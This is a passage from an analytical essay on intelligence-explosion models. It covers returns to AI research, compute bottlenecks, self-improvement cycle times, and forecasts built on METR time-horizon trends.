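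Scales can also make progress look more explosive than it is. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 10 percent to 5 percent and then to 2.5 percent. Its share of correct answers rises by less each time and can never exceed 100 percent, but the average number of tasks per error doubles from 10 to 20 to 40. Ord notes that the time between such a system's failures would become infinite on the date it became perfectly reliable, though it would only have mastered one kind of task. Switching to a scale with a maximum can therefore remove a mathematical singularity, although taking a logarithm can't.

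Chalmers responds by limiting his argument to scales that match intuitive judgments of intelligence closely enough for "far beyond human" to keep its ordinary meaning. This rules out scales on which a hundredfold increase would be trivial, but it doesn't determine whether a system is 10 percent or 5 percent more intelligent than its maker, and the proportionality thesis depends on differences of that size.

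A scale based on research output would be easier to justify, because each system affects the next through its research output. Ord describes recent economic models that move toward such a scale by measuring computational efficiency. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. He points out that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labor rather than in intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

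## A model of AI research with falling returns

With a model that measures software efficiency instead of intelligence, we can calculate exactly how fast returns may fall before progress stops accelerating. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a world in which AI systems can do every task in AI research but computing hardware stays fixed. Faster progress would then have to come from software, which includes algorithms, training data and the programs built around a model. If that progress keeps speeding up, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

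Full automation would begin with a one-time jump in speed, because the computers that train an AI system can then run many copies of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Those computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson guess that the jump would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. Whether progress then speeds up further or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

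### Harder ideas and more researchers

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary AI researchers that write papers. At first the hardware can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same hardware can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes three papers and the one after that takes four and a half, because ideas are getting harder to find. Each doubling needs 50 percent more papers than the last, but the number of researchers doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1.

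If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, because the workforce only doubles each time.

The economist Charles Jones published a general equation for the production of ideas in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In AI research, A is software efficiency, the useful work that AI systems get from a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The parallel-research exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers can share the work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5 and a fixed workforce, each doubling of efficiency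 takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

As long as people do the research, L grows only when laboratories hire. Once AI does all of it, L depends on the software itself. Ord writes this as L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, and growth is hyperbolic. If the two exponents are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

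The table works through two cases with λ = 0.6. In both, computing power is fixed and the first doubling takes a month.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of harder ideas on the length of the next doubling | 1.41 times as long | 1.68 times as long |
| Effect of twice as many AI researchers on the pace | 1.52 times as fast | 1.52 times as fast |
| Net length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
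| Time to a thousandfold rise in efficiency | 7.5 months | 17 months |
| Time to a millionfold rise | 11 months | 5.3 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, so the model already includes Thorstad's point about diminishing returns. Progress accelerates in the left column because the growing workforce more than makes up for the difficulty. According to the equation, efficiency in that column becomes infinite after about 15 months, so something outside the model, such as the time needed to train each new system, would have to slow progress before then. Progress never accelerates in the right column, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in less than a year and a half.

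### Two quantities called r

Eth and Davidson combine the two exponents into one number, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If research effort grows exponentially, the returns equal λ/β. Progress accelerates after full automation if the returns are above 1. The cases in the table have returns of 1.2 and 0.8.

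Eth and Davidson use r for λ/β, but Ord uses it for the power of A in the growth equation, 1 + λ − β. Ord's r is 1.1 in the left column and 0.85 in the right. The two numbers are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but with λ = 1 and β = 0.25, Eth and Davidson's r is 4 and Ord's is 1.75. Below, "returns" always means λ/β.

The returns determine whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. If λ were 1 and the returns were still 1.2, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last, instead of 0.93.

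### Estimates of the returns

Before AI automates the work, researchers can estimate the returns by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Epoch AI found that image recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by counting people who had published papers involving both computer vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's central estimates for this and four other fields.

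| Field | Returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but its estimate has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also make a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median algorithm for problems with large datasets improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 4, a result they advise readers to treat with great caution.

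These figures leave out improvements that developers make after a system's main training, as well as new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Eth and Davidson think each omission could make the figures too low by up to a factor of two, and they put current returns at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past research benefited from growing computing power and an explosion on fixed hardware would not. Both adjustments are judgments, and the final range includes values at which progress would accelerate or slow.

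Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The central value for language models is 1.9, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two areas extend below 1.

From these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months, if nothing else slows it down. They start at the current pace, with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, and find that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last.

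But the calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's equation, λ is normally no higher than 1, because researchers who work in parallel tend to get in one another's way. With the same returns, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 37 months if it is 0.6. Progress still accelerates at these lower values, but the timing is much less certain than the figure of 17 months suggests.

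The data also have problems. Most of the estimates concern the computing needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a computer can run depends on the computing needed to use one. Author counts miss people in neighboring fields who contributed. Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big systems but much smaller ones in small systems. If many advances are like this, research on fixed hardware would have lower returns than it has had historically.

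Economists have mostly tested such equations against growth of a few percent a year, so applying them to a workforce of millions that doubles every few weeks is a long extrapolation. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their equation may be wrong. They defend it partly with experience curves, which show that the cost of many products falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. These curves support the general shape of the relationship, although producing more of something, such as solar panels, is different from doing more research.

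### Computing power for experiments

In the model so far, computers have been used only to run the researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes four possible bottlenecks: human labor for tasks that AI can't do, and computing power for each of three uses (running AI researchers, running experiments and training new systems). Critics of Eth and Davidson have concentrated on computing power for experiments.

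They argue that the slowest step limits the pace of research. AI systems could propose and program any number of experiments, but would still have to run them to find out which ideas work. Once the experiments are as well designed as possible, extra researchers add nothing. Later advances need more experiments because ideas get harder to find, so progress on fixed hardware slows.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Enough research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, even unlimited labor can speed up progress only up to a ceiling. Davidson calculates these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that labor and computing power start out equally important.

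| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Critics at Epoch AI cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates would cap the pace at between 2 and 100 times today's.

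Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the condition for acceleration. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If it is exactly 1, λ times labor's share must exceed β. With a share of one half, the worked example's λ of 0.6 becomes 0.3, which is less than the difficulty exponent of 0.5, so each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last instead of 0.93. If the elasticity is below 1, software can't keep accelerating on fixed hardware unless ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Progress could still speed up temporarily. With an elasticity of 0.83, it could in principle become about thirty times as fast before reaching the ceiling.

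Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, so they examined how much the companies shifted from staff toward computing. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they measured computing power directly, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labor can easily replace computing. When they instead counted the experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

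The estimates differ because the largest models grew so quickly. A unit of computing got cheaper, but an experiment near the size of the largest model got more expensive, and its cost rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which measure is right. They also lacked data on how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, even though the second estimate depends on that number, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

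Davidson's main reply to the critics is that more efficient software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If an experiment needs half as much, the same hardware can run twice as many, so the supposedly fixed input grows along with the workforce. This doesn't help if researchers must test every idea at nearly full size, because the largest models grow as well. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the number of nearly full-size experiments the world could run fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of computing. This is evidence against a strict bottleneck, but the number of researchers also grew over that decade, which may have hidden a weaker one.

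The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small models. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a key question is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. But predicting how well a known method will work at a larger size is easier than finding a new method that works only at that size.

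Davidson also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at the company were as good as the best one instead of the typical one, and the median guess was six times. That makes a ceiling of six times today's pace for unlimited superhuman labor look too low, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

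Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so bottlenecks would matter little at first but a lot later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise the effective computing power used for training by a factor of 100,000 in less than a year. Whitfill adds that the elasticity may change. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, an explosion could begin but not last.

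Company records can't easily settle whether computing power is a bottleneck, because companies chose their staff and computing budgets together. Ho and Whitfill called for direct tests in a 2025 article, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. One such test would give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they achieve. If a team with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, and its discoveries also worked in large models, the case for a bottleneck would be much weaker.

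### Efficiency and capability

Eth and Davidson's model also treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

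Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI systems produce per unit of computing on the tasks they can do, and capability is the share of research tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, the work left to people limits overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks without increasing the number of AI researchers. A software explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

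Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. Comparing the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain the pace.

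To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. If people did half of all research work, three doublings would reduce their share to about 3 percent. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and gets capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This result assumes that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's tests, which no one has established.

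Both central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, efficiency alone fell short. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. One estimate, 3.2-fold a year, is based on the falling price of achieving a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Used alone, that rate would give returns of about 1.4. Another estimate comes from experiments that retrained older types of AI model with and without particular innovations. These accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but only 2.6-fold of that didn't depend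 on models growing larger. The annual rate implied by the 2.6-fold gain, used alone, would give returns of about 0.1.

Tadepalli's model omits the computing power used for experiments. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it doesn't cover the full automation that Eth and Davidson assume. But it shows that AI could speed up its own progress before every task is automated.

### What the threshold argument requires

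In these models, the threshold argument doesn't require past progress to have been exponential. In the worked example with β = 0.5, a constant number of human researchers would have raised efficiency in proportion to the square of the time spent, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. Yet once AI does the research, the same difficulty exponent makes each doubling of efficiency take less time than the last. Ord notes that Moravec found something similar for computer speed. If speed grows with the square of time under human designers, it explodes once computers do the designing, but linear growth under human designers is not enough to lead to an explosion.

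A record of exponential progress isn't enough for a singularity either, because growing research effort may have sustained it, as with Moore's law. If software efficiency has doubled every year only because cumulative research effort doubled every nine months, the returns are 0.75, and progress would slow after AI took over the research on fixed hardware.

The returns also have to stay high enough. Eth and Davidson expect them to fall eventually to zero, because fixed hardware can do only so much, but see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. How much an explosion achieves depends on when returns fall. Suppose they start at 1.2, as in the left column of the worked example, and later drop to 0.8, as in the right column. If they drop after ten doublings, efficiency still rises a millionfold in about 17 months. If they drop after two, the same rise takes about four years.

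## Faster design cycles and the limit on how short they can get

The returns to software research determine whether progress speeds up, but in the equations behind them, every gain takes effect immediately. In practice, improvements come in rounds, because engineers must finish each system before it can help build the next. An older version of the threshold argument is based on these rounds, and in it an explosion follows even if machines get faster without getting any cleverer.

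### Computers that design faster computers

Yudkowsky set out this version on a mailing list in 1996. Computing power doubles every two years. Once AI researchers match human ones and take over the work, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years of the researchers' own working time. The first doubling still takes two calendar years. The AI researchers then run on machines twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year, the next two in six months, and so on. These times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to four years, so computing power becomes infinite four years after AI reaches the human level. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

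The argument needs both a threshold and a trend. If people keep designing the chips, computing power continues to double every two years. AI researchers continue to work at a constant speed if chips stop improving.

The trend is also slightly different from the usual Moore's law. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky writes the ordinary law as s = e^t, where s is computer speed and t is calendar time. He then replaces t with y, the amount of working time that researchers have spent, which gives s = e^y. Human brains run at a constant speed, so up to now a year of work has always taken a calendar year, and both formulas fit the record equally well. They diverge only when the researchers run on the chips. Working time then passes at the speed of the computers:

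dy/dt = s = e^y

The solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at the finite time C. No chart of past computing power can show which formula is right. Yudkowsky prefers the second because research, rather than the passing of time, makes chips faster.

His formula leaves out the growing number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of chip density has taken about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the AI researchers had to do that extra work by running faster rather than by adding researchers, each step would take 0.57 times as long as the last instead of half as long. The steps would then add up to about 4.7 years instead of four, so the extra research would delay the infinity but not prevent it.

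Yudkowsky's scenario also assumes that everything else in the chip industry speeds up, including factories and robots. He offers it as an illustration and says it isn't remotely realistic. He also calls Moore's law a red herring and doubts that AI depends on it. He uses the scenario to distinguish engineers who use computers from researchers who run on them. He guesses that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time from eighteen months to about seventeen. (A commenter objected that chip design already depends heavily on simulation, so the effect could be larger.) Researchers who run on chips would work 64 times as fast if they were moved to hardware six doublings ahead.

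The essay also considers what happens if Moore's law stalls. A stall that would last ten years with human engineers would last ten subjective years in the loop, which is eight weeks for researchers running at 64 times human speed. If it came right at the threshold, before any speed-up, the stall would last the full ten years. If the halt were permanent, the loop would stay at whatever speed it had reached.

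### Solomonoff's growing workforce

Chalmers and Ord both credit the speed loop to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. But *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) uses a somewhat different model, in which the number of AI researchers grows and the cost of computing halves every four years.

Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff's equations are

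dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

with A set so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together they give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic. Solomonoff calculated that the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long.

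To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the human field, would have cost $100 billion. Falling prices would bring that down to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036.

The exponential trend therefore sets the date of the threshold and drives growth after it. Solomonoff calls the continued fall in cost the critical part of his equations. He admits that for technologies nobody has discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". If prices stopped falling at the threshold and R were 0.1, the community would grow linearly and be only 2.1 times its original size after eleven years.

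Solomonoff thought infinity was "a bit high" and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. In his equations, that requires computing to become about 8,700 times cheaper. But if prices stopped falling after a thousandfold drop, the community would already be 34 times its original size and would be adding 100 times its original size every year. It would reach the hundredfold mark only about five months late.

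### Trends slower than exponential

The speed loop doesn't need Moore's law to be exponential. Suppose that every generation of computers takes the same amount of research, that the first takes two years, and that researchers working on the nth generation run n² times as fast as they did at the start. Their speeds are then 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the time for all the generations is

2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 3.3 years

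This is less than the four years for repeated doubling because n² is ahead for the first few generations, until doubling overtakes it at the seventh.

If speed rises in a straight line instead, as 1, 2, 3, 4, the total is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

These terms also shrink toward zero, but their sum has no limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, so do the next four terms, and so do the eight after that. An infinite number of generations would therefore take forever. Running the researchers on their own machines still turns linear progress into exponential progress. The thousandth generation arrives after about 15 years and the millionth after about 29, so speed doubles roughly every 17 months.

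Moravec found this difference between squared and linear relationships in 1999, after deciding that new knowledge can't always multiply computer speed, because it often makes old knowledge obsolete. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* then assumes that the power of each computer and the number of computers each grow only in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power therefore grows as the square of knowledge, which is enough for the model to reach infinity at a finite date.

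In his 2003 note, Moravec shows how far away that date can be. He considers a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to some power. Suppose it initially grows at a pace that would double it in two years. It becomes infinite after 2.9 years if the power is 2, 29 years if the power is 1.1, and 289 years if the power is 1.01. All three curves have a mathematical singularity, but the last would hardly differ from an exponential for decades.

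### Why the cycles have to shrink

Yudkowsky's loop reaches infinity after four years if researchers have to wait for each new machine. In the continuous version, where they benefit from every gain immediately, it takes 2.9 years. In his August 2026 paper, Ord shows that waiting can have a much larger effect. He calls the time for one full round of self-improvement the generation time.

He compares the process to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough that a smooth curve describes the rise well. A round of AI development can take months or years, so a smooth curve may be misleading.

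Under the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = A², with time in years, A grows from 1 to infinity in one year. If the gains instead arrive only once a year, so that each year A² is added to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after six years, about 10 trillion. The number of digits roughly doubles every year, but A is always finite.

A steeper rule would not change this, because only a finite number of one-year cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which growth depends on how large A was a fixed time earlier. With any fixed delay, however short, A grows double-exponentially but never reaches infinity in finite time.

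Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if it meets two conditions, and only then:

- The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the cycles continue. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. A grows extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite because the cycle lengths have no finite sum. In another example, the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. The cycle lengths have a finite sum, and A becomes infinite.

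The second example explodes very slowly. If the first cycle takes a year, A becomes infinite after about a century, but after 64 years it has gained only about 100. By then, an ordinary exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every year is above 10¹⁹. Knowing whether the equation has a singularity is therefore very little help in predicting what will happen within a lifetime.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the annual series above, A takes a year to double at first. By the fifth year it doubles about every five weeks, although a cycle still takes a year. A forecaster who plotted only the doubling times would see them fall toward zero and might wrongly infer that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Rising growth rates can mislead in the same way. If a measure of AI grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern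 continues, its growth is super-exponential but it never reaches infinity. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

Economists' power-law equations do not allow super-exponential growth that stays finite, but Ord argues that such growth becomes the normal case once a model includes cycles.

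### A shortest cycle of one month

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out soon if nothing else improved. AI could also shorten its own training, as Eth and Davidson have considered, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum too.

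Suppose the minimum is one month, and each cycle doubles the speed of AI research. The first five cycles last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The next would last about three weeks, but the minimum makes it and every later cycle last a month. After 46.5 months, AI research is 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on its speed doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth. At month 48, when the speed would become infinite without the minimum, it has reached 64 times the starting speed.

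The table gives the months needed for speed to double 10, 20 and 30 times, or grow by factors of roughly a thousand, a million and a billion.

| Shortest possible cycle | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (no shortening) | 240 | 480 | 720 |
| 6 months | 84 | 144 | 204 |
| 1 month | 51.5 | 61.5 | 71.5 |
| 1 day | 48 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| No minimum | just under 48 | just under 48 | just under 48 |

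If design cycles can't get shorter than one month, a millionfold gain takes a little over five years, only about a year longer than with no minimum. With a six-month minimum, it takes twelve years. If cycles never get shorter, it takes forty.

These figures also assume that every cycle doubles the speed. If each cycle instead adds a fixed 32 to the speed once cycles reach one month, growth is linear from then on. A thousandfold gain comes at about month 78, but a millionfold gain takes some 2,700 years. In both cases, the minimum cycle time prevents the speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, and the gain per cycle determines whether growth is exponential or linear.

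### From the explosion to the S-curve

Ord expects that an explosion could pass through several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially while people do the research. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. When generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, provided that each cycle still multiplies ability by about the same factor. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and growth slows, making the later part of the curve logistic.

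In the one-month example, the super-exponential phase lasts just under four years. If the ceiling is a million times the starting speed, AI reaches half the ceiling around month 61 and 90 percent of it about three months later. This curve would level off, as critics say growth must, but only after a millionfold gain.

The ceiling could be much lower. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. AI may be unable to learn some skills because the training data lacks what it needs, such as knowledge that people never write down. The first self-improving systems might also have flaws that stop the process early. Chalmers is more optimistic about the ceiling and doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical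 limits.

A finite limit on speed weakens a claim Yudkowsky made in 1996. Hanson had suggested that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve themselves. Yudkowsky replied that recursive Moore's law would outpace any growth in difficulty. That is true if speed becomes infinite, because any finite amount of work then fits into the time available, but not if speed stops rising. Suppose each improvement in intelligence takes 50 percent more work than the last. While speed doubles with every step, each step takes 25 percent less time than the one before. Once speed is constant, each step takes 50 percent more time, so Hanson's objection applies again.

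If intelligence does keep rising, a modest increase in speed makes a large difference. At two years each, Chalmers's 49 generations of 10 percent gains would take 98 years. With the cycles of the one-month example, they would take about seven and a half years. This requires computers to become only 32 times faster, so Moore's law could end after five more doublings. But if the gains in intelligence shrink too quickly to add up to a hundredfold rise, shorter cycles only bring AI to its limit sooner.

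## Forecasts of when the threshold will be crossed

Models of self-improvement begin when AI takes over AI research. To forecast when that will happen, people who hold the threshold argument have nearly always gone back to extrapolating trends. Early forecasters used trends in computer speed, and recent ones use trends in measurements of what AI can do.

### Dates from hardware

| Forecaster | Prediction | Method | Outcome by December 2026 |
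|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine before 2000, more probably than not | Expected computer speeds and a guess at the cost | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Steady improvement in hardware | Open until 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Hardware trends | Did not happen, but he had withdrawn the date long before |

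Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he admitted that the hardware might arrive without the software. The same problem affects all three forecasts and Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, because a hardware trend can be used to predict when machines will reach a given speed, but not when they will have a given ability.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) still divide the problem this way. In *From AGI to ASI*, they consider the growth of computing power fairly predictable, but not what AI will be able to do with it. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get about 11, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective computing power would be about a thousand times higher by the end of the decade. That increase could produce anything from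 exponential growth in ability to the linear gains that Thorstad cites.

### How METR measures the time horizon

Many recent forecasters therefore start from a measure of AI ability, METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

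A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the AI's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

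METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023. The previous version of the test, which had fewer tasks, gave 165 days for the period since 2023. The estimate of the recent pace therefore depends noticeably on which tasks METR includes.

METR fitted straight lines, exponentials and hyperbolas to the results for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and the curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, as with Modis's population curves.

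### Limits of the task set

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test has too few long tasks. This makes some forecasts hard to check. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a trend-based forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within a few months Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, which made the forecast look too low, but METR's test can't reliably distinguish 24 hours from 40. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

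*How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most when it was written, so one or two extra successes would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine learning tasks, which AI companies train their models to do.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

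The tasks are also tidier than most work, since each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can score. The people whose times set the human baseline knew little about the project beforehand. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

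### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose AI can take over AI research once its horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year. Starting from 16 hours, that takes about seven doublings, because 16 × 2⁷ is 2,048. A target a thousand times higher takes about seventeen doublings. The table shows how many months it takes to reach each target.

| Doubling time | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to 2 million hours |
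|---|---|---|
| 4 months, constant | 28 | 68 |
| 7 months, constant | 49 | 119 |
| 4 months at first, each a tenth longer than the last | 38 | 162 |
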